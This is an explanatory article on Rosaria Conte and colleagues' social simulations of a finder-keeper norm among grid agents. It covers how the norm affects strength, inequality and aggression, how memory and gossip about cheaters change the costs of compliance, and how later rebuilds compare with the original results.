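# Rosaria Conte's simulations of norms, aggression and the costs of compliance

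## The question and the simulated world

Social simulation is the study of societies through small computer models of them. A researcher writes rules of behaviour for individual agents, puts many of them into a shared environment, and records what happens to the population. In the mid-1990s two Italian cognitive scientists, Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, used this method to study social norms, the rules that members of a group generally follow and expect one another to follow. Their agents search a grid for food and can rob others that are eating. Only some populations have a norm against this robbery. Mario Paolucci joined them for a sequel, *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci, 1998), which studies which agents lose out when only some obey the norm.

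The first study appeared as a chapter in Gilbert and Conte's collection *Artificial Societies* (1995). In *Homo Socionicus*, a survey of simulation models of norms, Neumann (2008) called it the classical model of the tradition that grew out of artificial intelligence, where agents have at least some internal decision process. His classic from the game-theoretic tradition was Robert Axelrod's 1986 model, in which norms spread because agents punish offenders.

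### Norms as traffic rules

Computer scientists had a practical reason to think about norms in the early 1990s. One Stanford project planned to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department, and the robots would get in each other's way. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposed a social law, fixed in advance, such as requiring every robot to keep to the right of the path. Such a law rules out some plans, in this case those that involve driving on the left, but each programmer can assume that the other robots will obey it too. The paper found two alternatives inadequate. If a single programmer planned for every interaction, somebody would have to reprogram all the robots whenever one arrived or left. If the robots resolved each conflict as it arose, they might end up negotiating at every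 step.

They worked the idea out for robots on a square grid with n cells to a side, where two robots in the same cell count as a collision. The designer has to restrict the robots enough to prevent collisions, but no more than necessary. The simplest law sends all the robots along one snaking route through every cell. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but one may have to tour the whole grid, on the order of n² steps, to reach a nearby cell. A second law, for robots that can detect their neighbours, also prevents collisions and leaves the robots far more freedom.

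Hardly anyone in this picture has a motive to break the rule, because a robot that keeps right loses little as long as the others do too. The same is true of a well-known example by the philosopher David Lewis, which Saam and Harrer (1999) retell in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies*. A telephone call drops, and each party has to choose between ringing back and waiting. Both want to resume the call, but they need a convention to settle who rings back.

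Conte and Castelfranchi thought that this left out much of what norms are. They took from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart the idea that norms prescribe conduct and are expected to conflict at times with the interests of those who must follow them. For example, a hungry agent next to another's food would do better in the short term by breaking a rule against taking it. According to Saam and Harrer, the two also complained that game theory had no general account of norms as prescriptions, with conventions as a special case, and that it could not fully explain norms that benefit a group without benefiting each member. So they asked whether a norm can limit aggression, and how doing so affects a population's strength and equality.

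### The grid and its inhabitants

There are three good later descriptions of the 1995 model's rules. Two are by researchers who rebuilt the model:Ствller and Petta (2001), who used their own agents in *Introducing Emotions into the Computational Study of Social Norms*, and Saam and Harrer. The third is in a handbook chapter by Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017), *Reputation for Complex Societies*. The three agree on nearly everything, and their differences usually concern who owns the food.

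The world is a grid of 10 by 10 cells with joined edges, so an agent walking off one side reappears on the opposite side and every cell has four neighbours. At the start, the program scatters 50 agents and 25 food items at random. A cell has room for one agent and one food item. Each agent begins with a strength of 40, and each food item is worth 20. Strength is the agent's energy, which rises when it eats and falls when it moves or fights. Half the cells hold an agent, so each agent has on average two others next to it, and there is one food item for every two agents.

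An agent "sees" food and other agents in the four cells directly above, below, left and right of its own. It "smells" food, but not agents, in the eight cells two steps away. Time runs in rounds, called games in the original papers. In each round, every agent that is not already eating goes down a fixed list of actions and takes the first one its situation allows.

| Order | Action | When the agent takes it | Cost in strength |
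|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eat | There is food on its own cell | 0 |
| 2 | Move to food it sees | Free food lies in a neighbouring cell | 1 |
| 3 | Move to food it smells | Free food lies two steps away | 1 |
| 4 | Attack | A neighbour is eating and the agent's strategy permits an attack | 4 |
| 5 | Move at random | A neighbouring cell is free | 1 |
| 6 | Stay | Nothing else is possible | 0 |

Attacking comes fourth, so even the most aggressive agent robs others only when there is no free food within two steps.

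A meal takes two rounds. The eater can do nothing else during that time, and only then can others attack it. When it finishes, it gains 20 units of strength and the program puts a new food item on a randomly chosen cell, which keeps the supply at 25. Since agents can consume each item at most once every two rounds, the population can gain at most 250 units a round, an average of 5 per agent. One run of the simulation, called a match, lasts 2,000 rounds, so the maximum average gain is 10,000 per agent. The population falls further below this maximum with every round a food item lies undiscovered, every step and every fight.

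All agents act at once. If several head for the same cell, the program picks one at random to move there, and the rest stay where they are.

### What a fight costs

The stronger agent wins a fight and takes the food. If the two are equally strong, the agent already eating keeps it. Both agents lose 4 units of strength whatever the outcome.

If a neighbour of strength 70 attacks an eater of strength 60, each loses 4, leaving the neighbour at 66 and the eater at 56. The attacker is stronger, so it gets the food. If it finishes the meal undisturbed, it ends at 86, and the two have 142 between them. Had the neighbour not attacked, the eater would have finished its meal at 80 and the neighbour would have stayed at 70, for a total of 150. The attack transfers 20 units from the eater to the neighbour and destroys 8.

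The theft also widens the gap between the two agents. They were 10 units apart before the meal, and without the attack they would have been 10 apart after it, with the order reversed. After the theft they are 30 apart. Under these rules, a successful theft always widens the gap, whatever numbers are chosen, because only a stronger agent can win and it takes the meal from a poorer one.

A failed attack transfers no food but still leaves the pair worse off. If a neighbour of strength 50 had attacked the same eater, the two would still have lost 8 units between them.

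Several agents can attack one eater in the same round. The strongest attacker gets the food if it is stronger than the eater, and the program breaks ties among attackers at random. The eater loses 4 units of strength for each attacker. If three neighbours attack the eater of strength 60, it loses 12 units and they lose 12 between them, for a total of 24 over a meal worth 20. With four attackers, the most that can stand around one cell, the total loss is 32. Such group attacks are a real possibility in a grid this full, and they mean that uncontrolled aggression drains more strength than the single encounter suggests.

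### Who owns the food

Conte and Castelfranchi tested a finder-keeper norm, which forbids attacking an agent that is eating food it owns. Agents come to own food that is near them. Staller and Petta write that at the beginning of a match, agents receive the items within their territory, the four cells around them. Saam and Harrer describe the same rule and add that each item carries a flag, so every agent knows who owns it. Giardini and colleagues write that ownership is assigned when each item is created, and that one item may have up to five owners. Five is the number of agents that fit on a cell and its four neighbours.

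Their version makes more sense for a long match, because agents will have eaten the original 25 items within a small fraction of the 2,000 rounds, after which the norm would otherwise have nothing to protect. It also implies that almost all food has an owner, because with 50 agents spread at random over 100 cells, a new item lands with nobody on or next to its cell only about 3 times in 100. *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms* (Hales, 2002), another reconstruction, uses a simpler rule that gives each item to the nearest agent.

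An agent does not always get to eat the food it owns. It may be busy or wander off, and another agent may reach the food first. The norm does not protect an agent that is eating food it does not own.

### Three strategies

Agents differ only in what they do at the fourth line of the list, when no free food is in reach and a neighbour is eating. Blind agents attack with no information about their own strength or the eater's. Strategic agents, which some of the papers call utilitarian, can read the eater's strength and attack only if it is no greater than their own. Normative agents check the flag on the food and attack unless it marks the food as the eater's.

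| The eater is | Blind agent | Strategic agent | Normative agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, eating its own food | Attacks and wins | Attacks and wins | Holds back |
| Weaker, eating food it does not own | Attacks and wins | Attacks and wins | Attacks and wins |
| Stronger, eating its own food | Attacks and loses | Holds back | Holds back |
| Stronger, eating food it does not own | Attacks and loses | Holds back | Attacks and loses |

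Normative agents are blind agents with one prohibition added. Where the prohibition does not apply, they will attack an eater they have no chance of beating. Blind and normative populations differ only in the norm, so comparing them isolates its effect. Normative agents differ from strategic ones in two ways, since they follow the norm and do not avoid stronger opponents. Hales's normative agents follow the norm and also avoid stronger opponents, so they are more cautious than the originals.

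The sources also disagree slightly on the strategic rule. Giardini and colleagues write that these agents attack only weaker eaters, while the other accounts give the rule as "no stronger". The two versions differ only when attacker and eater are equally strong, in which case the eater keeps its food anyway. Under the looser rule, strategic agents sometimes waste 8 units between them on a fight the attacker cannot win.

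### What the experiments record

An experiment consists of 100 matches of 2,000 rounds each, with agents and food scattered afresh for each match. The researchers recorded three quantities per match and averaged each over the 100 matches. The first is the agents' average strength at the end, which Giardini and colleagues describe as a measure of efficiency. The second is the standard deviation of the agents' final strengths, or roughly how far a typical agent lies from the average, which they use to measure inequality and therefore fairness. For 50 agents with final strengths s₁ to s₅₀ and average m, it is the square root of the mean of the squared differences (sᵢ − m)². Some published tables label it "Var", although it is not a variance. The third is the number of attacks during the match.

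The standard deviation is in units of strength, so if every agent in a population became twice as strong, measured inequality would double even though nobody's share had changed. The number of attacks includes failed attacks and those that the norm allows, so it measures aggression rather than violations of the norm, which never occur in a population made up only of normative agents.

### A norm that nobody can break

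The norm is part of the program. When the eater owns the food, attacking is missing from a normative agent's list of options. The agent does not consider whether to respect ownership, and has no belief that it ought to.

This fits poorly with what Conte and Castelfranchi were arguing elsewhere at the time. Saam and Harrer summarise their theory, which distinguishes several ways of putting a norm into an agent. A built-in constraint removes an action. A built-in goal competes with the agent's other goals and may lose. A built-in obligation is something the agent represents as an obligation and can disregard if it accepts the consequences. Constraints are the most reliable and the least flexible: the agent always carries them out, cannot learn new ones while the program runs, and cannot repair one that works badly. Conte and Castelfranchi most wanted agents that would recognise a norm and reason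 about it, but they conceded that they were far from being able to test such designs against simpler ones. They implemented the constraint. In that respect the finder-keeper norm works just like a social law for robots, and they differ from Shoham and Tennenholtz in what they use the norm for. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, later insisted that a rule counts as a norm only if violation is possible, a test that the rule built into the normative agents of 1995 would fail.

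Staller and Petta say the simplicity was deliberate. The study was about the norm as a social object, about what general obedience does to a population, and agents with a few elementary routines were enough for that. But these agents are more rigid than people, who may keep a norm one day and break it the next. An agent that begins a match as normative is still normative 2,000 rounds later, however often its neighbours have robbed it.

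## What the norm does for a population and for those who obey it

The researchers compared the three strategies in two sets of experiments. In one, all 50 agents followed the same strategy. In the other, 25 followed one strategy and 25 another. No agent in either set could remember who had robbed it.

### Everyone follows the same strategy

Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) give these averages over 100 matches for populations with a single strategy. The percentages are calculated from their figures.

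| Strategy | Average strength | Inequality | Inequality as a share of average strength | Attacks per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4,287 | 1,443 | 34% | 9,235 |
| Strategic | 4,727 | 1,775 | 38% | 4,634 |
| Normative | 5,585 | 604 | 11% | 3,018 |

The normative population does best on all three measures. Its agents end up 30% stronger than blind agents and 18% stronger than strategic ones. These differences are too large to be due to chance, because average strength varied little between matches. The standard deviation was 204 for blind populations, 135 for strategic ones and 27 for normative ones.

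Normative agents still fight over food that the eater does not own. A normative population makes about 1.5 attacks a round, compared with 2.3 in a strategic population and 4.6 in a blind one.

Most of the population shares in the gain. A normative agent one standard deviation below its population's average has a strength of 4,981, more than the average strategic agent.

Strategic populations are richer than blind ones but also more unequal. Hales explains that strong agents in such a population are unlikely to be attacked, so they gain strength while weak agents lose it. An agent that happens to find a few meals early can rob more of its neighbours and is at risk from fewer of them, and each theft makes the next one easier.

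This cannot be the whole explanation, because the stronger agent also wins every fight in a blind population. Strong eaters there lose 4 units each time a weaker agent attacks them, but the attacker also loses 4, so the gap between the two stays the same. The choice of victim may matter more. A blind agent standing between a stronger and a weaker eater picks one at random, while a strategic agent always robs the weaker one. A larger share of strategic attacks therefore moves food from the weak to the strong.

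The finder-keeper norm interrupts this process because ownership depends on where food appears, not on strength. A weak agent eating its own food is as safe as a strong one. Food appears at random, so luck largely evens out over 2,000 rounds.

### How much of the gain comes from fighting less

The obvious explanation for the normative population's greater strength is that it loses less in fights. The published figures allow a rough check. Each attack destroys 8 units, so the average loss per agent is the number of attacks times 8, divided by the 50 agents. That comes to about 1,478 units in a blind population, 741 in a strategic one and 483 in a normative one.

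By fighting less, normative agents therefore save about 995 units compared with blind agents, roughly three quarters of their total advantage of 1,298. Compared with strategic agents, they save only about 259 units, less than a third of their total advantage of 858.

Even these estimates are a little high, because an agent that does not attack usually takes a random step instead, which uses 1 unit. Each avoided attack therefore saves closer to 7 units than 8. Using 7 lowers the savings to about 870 and 226.

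The calculation treats the strength figures as averages per agent, as Saam and Harrer define them. Hales calls them totals for the population, but the table's standard deviation of 1,443 rules that out. If 50 agents shared 4,287 units, the standard deviation could be no more than about 600, even if one agent held everything.

The rest of the advantage over strategic agents, about 599 units each, equals 30 meals per agent over the match. Fewer interrupted meals are a likely source. In Hales's version of the model, a thief has to start the meal from the beginning, and in the meantime nobody gains strength from it and no new food appears. Hales notes that several agents can keep snatching the same item from one another without anyone eating it. The norm prevents many of these interruptions, so more food should get eaten. The researchers recorded strength, inequality and attacks but not meals,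 and this explanation remains untested.

Comparing the two populations without the norm also suggests that fighting costs don't fully explain how their results differ. Strategic agents lose about 736 fewer units to fighting than blind agents but finish only 440 units ahead, so they must have eaten less, walked more, or both. Extra walking by agents that hold back from an attack could account for at most about 92 units of the roughly 296-unit shortfall.

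### Half the population obeys

The norm looks much less attractive when only some agents follow it. Hales reprints the original results for populations split into two groups of 25.

| Population | Group | Average strength | Inequality within the group | Attacks by the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind and strategic | Blind | 4,142 | 1,855 | 4,686 |
| | Strategic | 4,890 | 1,287 | 2,437 |
| Blind and normative | Blind | 5,221 | 1,393 | 4,911 |
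| | Normative | 4,124 | 590 | 1,856 |
| Strategic and normative | Strategic | 5,897 | 1,219 | 3,168 |
| | Normative | 2,634 | 651 | 2,034 |

Normative agents finish with less strength than whichever group they share the grid with. The gap is 1,097 units with blind agents and 3,263 with strategic agents. When they share the grid with strategic agents, they end up with less than half the strength they would have if everyone obeyed the norm.

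Suppose a food item appears next to both a normative agent and a slightly stronger strategic agent, so that both own it. If the normative agent reaches the food first, the strategic agent attacks and takes it. If the strategic agent gets there first, the normative agent leaves it alone, because the norm protects any owner, including one that robs others. The strategic agent gets the food in both cases. Even if it were weaker, the normative agent would not attack it.

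The advantage then grows, because each stolen meal makes the strategic agent stronger, which gives it more possible victims among its normative neighbours. As the gap in strength widens, more of the attacks that the norm still allows against strategic agents fail, and the normative attacker loses another 4 units each time. By the end of a match, the gap between the group averages is 2.7 times the standard deviation among the strategic agents, so a typical normative agent can defeat very few of them.

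Blind agents exploit the norm in the same way but waste much of what they gain on attacks, including hopeless ones. Each makes about 196 attacks over a match, compared with 127 for a strategic agent in the same position. This keeps the gap between blind and normative agents smaller, and normative agents win more of their fights.

Inequality among the norm followers stays low in absolute terms, but partly because their average strength is low. When they are mixed with strategic agents, the standard deviation of their strength is 25% of their average, compared with 21% for the strategic agents.

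When half the agents obey the norm, the effect on the whole population depends on how the other half behaves. If the other half is blind, the population does better than when every agent is blind. Average strength across both groups is about 4,673, which is 386 higher, and total attacks fall from 9,235 to 6,767. Combining the two groups' averages and standard deviations gives an overall inequality of roughly 1,200, down from 1,443.

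With strategic agents, the result is the opposite. The two groups average about 4,266, which is 461 below an all-strategic population and no better than an all-blind one. Overall inequality rises from 1,775 to roughly 1,900, and total attacks rise from 4,634 to 5,202, even though half the agents obey a norm against attacking. Strategic agents find more eaters weaker than themselves and attack more often, while normative agents add attacks that a strategic agent would avoid. The extra fighting accounts for only about 91 of the 461 lost units, so here too the population probably eats less.

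### The date of the figures

The two sets of experiments can be meaningfully compared only if the same version of the program produced both, and later researchers disagree about where the figures come from. Hales attributes them all to the 1995 chapter, but the single-strategy figures match the 1998 paper exactly, and Saam and Harrer credit them to it. Staller and Petta explain that the 1998 researchers reran the original study. The absolute numbers in the 1995 chapter were much lower, although the proportions among the three strategies were similar. Staller and Petta did not know why the numbers had changed and found no reason in the 1998 paper.

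The split-population figures almost certainly date from 1998 as well. In their abstract, Castelfranchi and colleagues present interaction between groups with different strategies as the new step in the 1998 paper, and Saam and Harrer also place the mixed populations in that study. The results fit this date too, since the mix of blind and strategic agents averages 4,516, almost exactly halfway between the 1998 figures for all-blind and all-strategic populations. Results from the earlier program should have been much lower.

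### Good for the group, costly for its followers

The two sets of figures are now comparable, so they show what each half of the population would gain by changing its strategy. The next table gives the average strength of 25 agents following the strategy on the left, depending on what the other 25 do.

| Strategy of this half | Other half blind | Other half strategic | Other half normative |
|---|---|---|---|
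| Blind | 4,287 | 4,142 | 5,221 |
| Strategic | 4,890 | 4,727 | 5,897 |
| Normative | 4,124 | 2,634 | 5,585 |

Strategic aggression gives the highest strength in every column, so each half does best by being strategic, whatever the other half does. But if both halves are strategic, they end up with 4,727, when they could have had 5,585 by both obeying the norm. The choice between these two strategies is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of a situation where each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if they cooperated.

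The comparison treats each half of the population as a single player. The experiments always assigned a strategy to 25 agents at once, so they do not show what an agent would gain if it alone abandoned the norm.

If half of a normative population switched to blind aggression, the deserters would badly hurt the remaining norm followers, but would themselves fall from 5,585 to 5,221 units. Deserters gain only if they can tell which victims are weak enough to rob. Even then they gain just 312 units each, while the agents that keep to the norm lose 2,951.

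The simplest measure of the cost of compliance is the gap between normative agents and the agents they live with. That gap is 1,097 units when the others are blind and 3,263 when they are strategic. The larger figure overstates the cost of the norm, because strategic agents also save strength by avoiding fights they cannot win. A fairer measure compares how normative agents and blind agents, which lack only the norm, do against the same opponents.

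Whether an agent gains or loses by obeying the prohibition depends on how the others behave. Obeying leaves each agent 1,508 units worse off against strategic opponents, the difference between 4,142 and 2,634, but only 163 units worse off against blind opponents. Against opponents who also obey, each agent is 364 units better off.

Agents who ignore the norm benefit in every case. Strategic agents finish 1,007 units stronger when the other half is normative than when it is blind, and blind agents finish 934 stronger. This supports the claim in the 1998 abstract that the norm disadvantages only normative agents, while others benefit from their presence.

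In 1995 Conte and Castelfranchi drew a distinction that helps describe these results. As Saam and Harrer report it, a rule is distributively rational if it leads in the long run to the best outcome, or the least harm, for all the agents, and collectively rational if it leads to the best outcome for the group as a whole, even if some members lose. Conte and Castelfranchi also allowed for norms that serve one part of a society at the expense of the rest, such as those that protect a privileged group.

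Judged by average strengths, the finder-keeper norm can fall into any of these categories. When everyone adopts it, the whole population gains and the differences between agents shrink, so it comes close to serving everybody. When half of a blind population adopts it, the population's average rises but the followers end up slightly worse off. When half adopts it and the other half is strategic, both the followers and the population as a whole end up worse off, and only the agents that break the norm gain.

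Castelfranchi and colleagues also varied how densely agents filled the grid, and found that normative agents did better in harsher, more crowded conditions. But as long as agents could not exchange information about one another, they never did as well as the agents who cheated, even at the most extreme densities.

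## Whether remembering and reporting cheaters removes the cost

The finder-keeper norm protects even owners that rob others. In later experiments in the 1998 study, Castelfranchi and colleagues let norm followers withdraw this protection from agents that had attacked them, and then let the norm followers warn one another. They call the strategic agents in these experiments cheaters, and the norm followers that keep track of them respectful agents.

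### Marks and shared lists

Each respectful agent keeps a list of every agent in the population, all marked "respectful" at the start of a match. Squazzoni, reviewing Conte and Paolucci's 2002 book *Reputation in Artificial Societies*, calls this a rule of presumed innocence. If another agent attacks a respectful agent that is eating its own food, the victim marks the attacker as a cheater. From then on, the victim no longer refrains from attacking the cheater when the cheater is eating its own food. Hales adds that these marks are permanent.

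The marks are always correct, because a respectful agent attacks an owner only if it has already marked that owner, so it never gives another respectful agent a reason to mark it. The lists can stay incomplete, though, because cheaters attack only eaters no stronger than themselves. A strong respectful agent may spend a whole match near a weaker cheater without learning that it cheats.

An agent's image of the others is what it learns from its own encounters with them. A respectful agent has to suffer an attack from a cheater before it can recognize that cheater, so with 25 respectful agents and 25 cheaters, it takes at least 625 attacks for every respectful agent to recognize every cheater.

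Gossip lets respectful agents identify the cheaters after far fewer attacks. A respectful agent copies the list of known cheaters from each neighbour in the four adjacent cells that it believes to be respectful. A cheater it has not yet identified may be among these neighbours, but has no list to copy. If the news reaches everybody, 25 attacks, one by each cheater, can expose the whole group. Passing on the news uses no strength and takes no time.

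Conte and Paolucci later built a theory on the difference between image and reputation, with reputation arising when evaluations circulate. Giardini and colleagues explain that knowing an agent's reputation means believing that others hold a certain opinion of it, without necessarily sharing that opinion. Someone can know that a dentist has a good reputation and still doubt that he deserves it. The 1998 agents cannot make this distinction because they adopt every mark they receive.

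### How to treat a known cheater

The researchers tried three strategies for dealing with agents marked as cheaters. Squazzoni describes the "absolute" strategy as enforcing the norm with any agent, which presumably means that a cheater's food stays as safe as anyone else's. Under the "rational" strategy, a respectful agent treats a marked cheater as a strategic agent would, attacking only if the cheater is no stronger than itself. Under the "quasi-rational" strategy, it attacks marked cheaters regardless of their strength.

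Suppose a respectful agent of strength 60 has marked a cheater of strength 90, which is now eating its own food in the next cell. A quasi-rational agent attacks and loses the fight, which reduces each agent's strength by 4 units. A rational agent leaves this cheater alone, but would rob one of strength 50.

Rational retaliation usually benefits the attacker, which uses 4 units and gains 20 if it finishes the meal. Giardini and colleagues describe a familiar problem with punishment in experiments where people contribute to a common good. Punishing free riders leaves the punisher worse off, so those who contribute but leave the punishing to others do better. A rational respectful agent has no such reason to leave retaliation to others, but nobody punishes the strongest cheaters.

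Saam and Harrer object that this is not punishment, because a sanction requires a violation and the finder-keeper norm never applied to the cheaters, which the program defines as self-interested. On this reading, the respectful agents break the norm whenever they rob a cheater of its own food.

If the rule has become "do not attack owners who respect other owners", respectful agents never break it, but the experiments then test reciprocity among norm followers rather than the enforcement of a rule that binds everyone.

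### Memory enlarges the total, gossip divides it differently

The next table compares norm followers with and without these abilities, always in a population of 25 norm followers and 25 cheaters. The last three columns are calculated from the published averages.

| Ability of norm followers | Their strength | Cheaters' strength | Gap | Average of all 50 | Total attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
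| No memory | 2,634 | 5,897 | 3,263 | 4,266 | 5,202 |
| Image alone | 3,764 | 5,973 | 2,209 | 4,869 | 4,426 |
| Image and gossip | 4,734 | 4,968 | 234 | 4,851 | 4,448 |

Memory alone makes the norm followers 1,130 units stronger, a gain of 43%. The cheaters also finish 76 units stronger than before, a small difference but too large to be chance over 100 matches. The norm followers gain because the population as a whole grows stronger, not because they take strength from the cheaters.

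Part of the explanation may be that memory prevents hopeless attacks. Under rational retaliation, a respectful agent leaves a stronger marked cheater alone, even when the norm would allow an attack. This would explain why respectful agents' attacks fall from 2,034 a match to 1,284, even though marks allow them to attack more owners.

The drop of 750 attacks saves each respectful agent about 120 units. If all of those attacks would have been on cheaters, it saves each cheater about 120 units too, which may explain their slight gain. But 120 units is only a small part of the respectful agents' gain of 1,130, so they probably also eat more.

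Gossip, by contrast, gives the respectful agents another 970 units and takes 1,005 from the cheaters, while the population's average strength and the total number of attacks hardly change. The abstract by Castelfranchi and colleagues accurately describes this as redistributing the costs of normative strategies. It also says that reputation lets norm followers penalize transgression. In the figures, only gossip does so, because cheaters lose nothing when each victim keeps its knowledge to itself.

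Gossip also lowers cheaters' share of all attacks, from 71% with image alone to 54%. Weakened cheaters find fewer eaters they can beat, while better-informed respectful agents know of more owners they are allowed to rob. Giardini and colleagues suggest that gossip may also lead cheaters to obey the norm, but the drop is not evidence of this because cheaters in this model cannot start obeying it.

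Gossip creates a wide gap between strong and weak cheaters. The standard deviation of their strength rises from 1,314 to 2,130, or 43% of their average, compared with 16% among respectful agents. Under rational retaliation, both groups can rob a weak cheater of its own food, while hardly any agents attack a strong one.

Overall inequality across the two groups is roughly 1,900 without memory, 1,500 with image alone and 1,600 with gossip. Gossip almost closes the gap between the groups, but it leaves the population as a whole no more equal than image alone does.

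The remaining gap of 234 units is about 5% of the cheaters' strength. It is probably not due to chance, but matches varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of about 300 for each group's average. If the two averages varied independently, the respectful agents would have finished ahead in roughly three matches out of ten, compared with almost none with image alone.

Gossip brings the norm followers close to parity with the cheaters but not beyond it. A plausible reason is that once the norm followers know every cheater, the two groups rob each other on much the same terms, with the stronger agent taking food from the weaker. But cheaters tend to keep any lead they built up before the others found them out.

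### A disagreement about image

Later accounts are less favourable to memory without gossip. In Squazzoni's summary of the 2002 book, image slightly raises the cheaters' strength and slightly lowers that of the norm followers. The 1998 table agrees with the claim about cheaters but contradicts the one about norm followers. Giardini and colleagues write that individually acquired knowledge gave norm followers no significant advantage, and in Hales's rebuild the gain was only 70 units.

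The 1998 table is the best evidence for what the original program did, since it gives both the averages and their spread. The book may describe runs of a different version, or someone may have compared the result with the wrong baseline, since 3,764 would be a slight drop from the 4,124 units that normative agents reach among blind agents. But in every account, image alone leaves the norm followers far behind the cheaters.

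### Whether cheating still pays

Image alone leaves the two halves of a population in a prisoner's dilemma. A half that follows the norm while the other is strategic gets 3,764 units, but it would get 4,727 if it were strategic too. When both halves follow the norm, each gets 5,585, but either could get 5,973 by becoming strategic.

Gossip removes the dilemma. The next table gives the average strength of 25 agents following the strategy on the left.

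| Strategy of this half | Other half strategic | Other half respectful, with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 4,727 | 4,968 |
| Respectful, with gossip | 4,734 | 5,585 |

The figure of 5,585 comes from the all-normative population. Gossip would make no difference there because nobody attacks an owner, so there is nothing to report.

Against strategic opponents, agents now do no worse by obeying the norm, since the difference of 7 units is well within chance variation. Against respectful opponents, agents who desert the norm end up 617 units worse off. Norm followers who live with cheaters are still 851 units worse off than they would be if everyone obeyed, but they would gain nothing by becoming cheaters.

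A lone cheater among 49 gossiping norm followers might fare differently, because it would have many more victims but also many more agents warning one another about it.

### Crowding and unequal groups

Normative agents did better on crowded grids, a result Castelfranchi and colleagues compared with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people need binding rules because life without them is so harsh. When many agents compete in a small space, pursuing individual advantage no longer makes the population richer. The researchers also concluded that knowledge has to spread fast for norm followers to compete with cheaters. Crowding should help it spread, because agents exchange news only with agents in adjacent cells.

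Rational retaliation did best when norm followers and cheaters were equally numerous, but quasi-rational retaliation did better whenever one group outnumbered the other.

This is surprising, because quasi-rational agents waste strength on fights they cannot win. But a failed attack also takes 4 units from the eater. Where respectful agents are the majority, many of them can wear down a strong cheater while each loses little. This explanation works less well where cheaters are the majority, because a few norm followers would then have to wear down many opponents.

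The result also brings back the problem that rational retaliation avoids. A quasi-rational agent that attacks a stronger cheater bears the cost of a punishment that benefits others, and would do better to let its neighbours attack. Giardini and colleagues therefore claim only that gossip evens out the costs between norm followers and cheaters when the two groups are balanced.

### Inheriting a list of cheaters

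These experiments fixed the size of each group in advance, so a successful strategy could not spread. In *Reproduction of Normative Agents*, Paolucci and Conte (1999) compared how well normative and strategic agents reproduce when agents know one another's reputations.

Squazzoni describes experiments from the 2002 book in which agents reproduce. Offspring inherit their parents' rules for attacking and can also inherit their knowledge of reputations. The normative strategy was not evolutionarily stable without this inherited knowledge, meaning that other strategies could spread through a population that followed it. When offspring did inherit the knowledge, normative agents reproduced faster than strategic ones.

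A likely reason is that a newborn norm follower with an empty list presumes everyone innocent. Cheaters its parent knew can rob it until it learns from experience or meets an informed neighbour. An inherited list protects it from the start against those cheaters, though not against newborn ones, which nobody has marked yet.

Paolucci and Conte cautiously concluded that acting for the good of others may have an adaptive advantage. They were arguing against the assumption that agents are egoists and that anything good in a society is either a by-product of social life or the work of institutions. Their conclusion depends on the condition about knowledge, because in the book's experiments a disposition to obey the norm did not survive by itself but did survive when parents also passed on what they knew about others.

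### False reports

So far the agents had passed on only true information. Paolucci (2000) studied false information in *False reputation in social control*, and he and Conte later covered it in a chapter of their book.

In the version Squazzoni describes, norm followers keep a record of respectful agents as well as cheaters, and both records can be wrong. A norm follower may record a stronger neighbour as respectful because it did not attack, even if the neighbour is a cheater that held back out of self-interest, for example because there was free food nearby. Since norm followers accept reports from agents they believe respectful, this cheater can influence what they believe about others. When neighbours disagree, the norm follower picks one report at random. The program also adds occasional copying errors.

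Conte and Paolucci call it leniency when a cheater gets a good reputation, and calumny when a norm follower gets a bad one. Leniency gave cheaters a considerable advantage, while calumny did norm followers much less harm. They therefore recommended passing on bad news even when it is uncertain, but good news only when it is certain. Saying nothing was also worse than spreading doubtful accusations.

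The 1998 figures help explain the asymmetry. If the 25 norm followers in a mixed population believed that every agent was a cheater, they would behave exactly like strategic agents and average 4,727 units, practically the same as with accurate gossip. If they believed that every agent was respectful, their average would fall back to 2,634, about 2,100 units lower.

Group averages also hide the harm that false accusations do to their victims. When norm followers rob a wrongly accused member of their own group, the food stays in the group, so its average strength falls only by the strength used in the fight. When a cheater steals a meal, the group loses the food as well.

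The rule about bad news therefore makes sense only where cheaters are common. In a population where everyone would otherwise obey, complete distrust lowers average strength from 5,585 to 4,727. False accusations can also multiply, because a norm follower acting on a rumour may attack a wrongly accused agent over food that agent owns, and the agent then marks the follower as a cheater.

Leniency can do even more damage when cheaters encourage it. Giardini and colleagues report that norm followers lost the entire advantage reputation had given them once cheaters began to bluff and overly favourable errors spread. They see similar leniency on the auction site eBay, where users leave mostly positive feedback. Bad ratings deter less under such a "courtesy equilibrium", and even a good seller may be tempted to sell poor goods because their score falls slowly.

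## Independent rebuilds and changed assumptions

All the main results so far came from one research group's program. Other researchers later rebuilt the model from its published description, and most then changed some of its assumptions. Hales wrote his version during a stay in Rome, where Conte and Paolucci answered his questions about the original.

### The same ranking, different numbers

The table compares three rebuilds with the figures from Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998). In each population, all 50 agents follow the same strategy. Each cell lists the results for the blind, strategic and normative populations, in that order.

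| Version | How agents act | Average strength | Inequality | Attacks per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi and colleagues | All at once | 4,287 / 4,727 / 5,585 | 1,443 / 1,775 / 604 | 9,235 / 4,634 / 3,018 |
| Saam and Harrer | In turn | 4,848 / 5,962 / 7,405 | 1,690 / 1,967 / 404 | 14,134 / 5,798 / 1,809 |
| Staller and Petta | All at once | 4,027 / 4,656 / 5,958 | 1,723 / 1,823 / 418 | 9,245 / 4,684 / 1,474 |
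| Hales | In random order | 3,863 / 4,134 / 4,451 | 1,652 / 1,880 / 479 | 15,943 / 5,120 / 940 |

Every rebuild reproduces the original ranking on all three measures. The size of the norm's advantage is less certain. Normative agents finish 18% stronger than strategic ones in the original, but 28% stronger in Staller and Petta's version and only 8% stronger in Hales's.

Staller and Petta kept the original timing, and their attack counts for blind and strategic populations match the original to within about 1%. Their normative agents attack only half as often as the original ones. The most likely cause is the rule for who owns the food, because it affects only normative agents and the published accounts of it differ.

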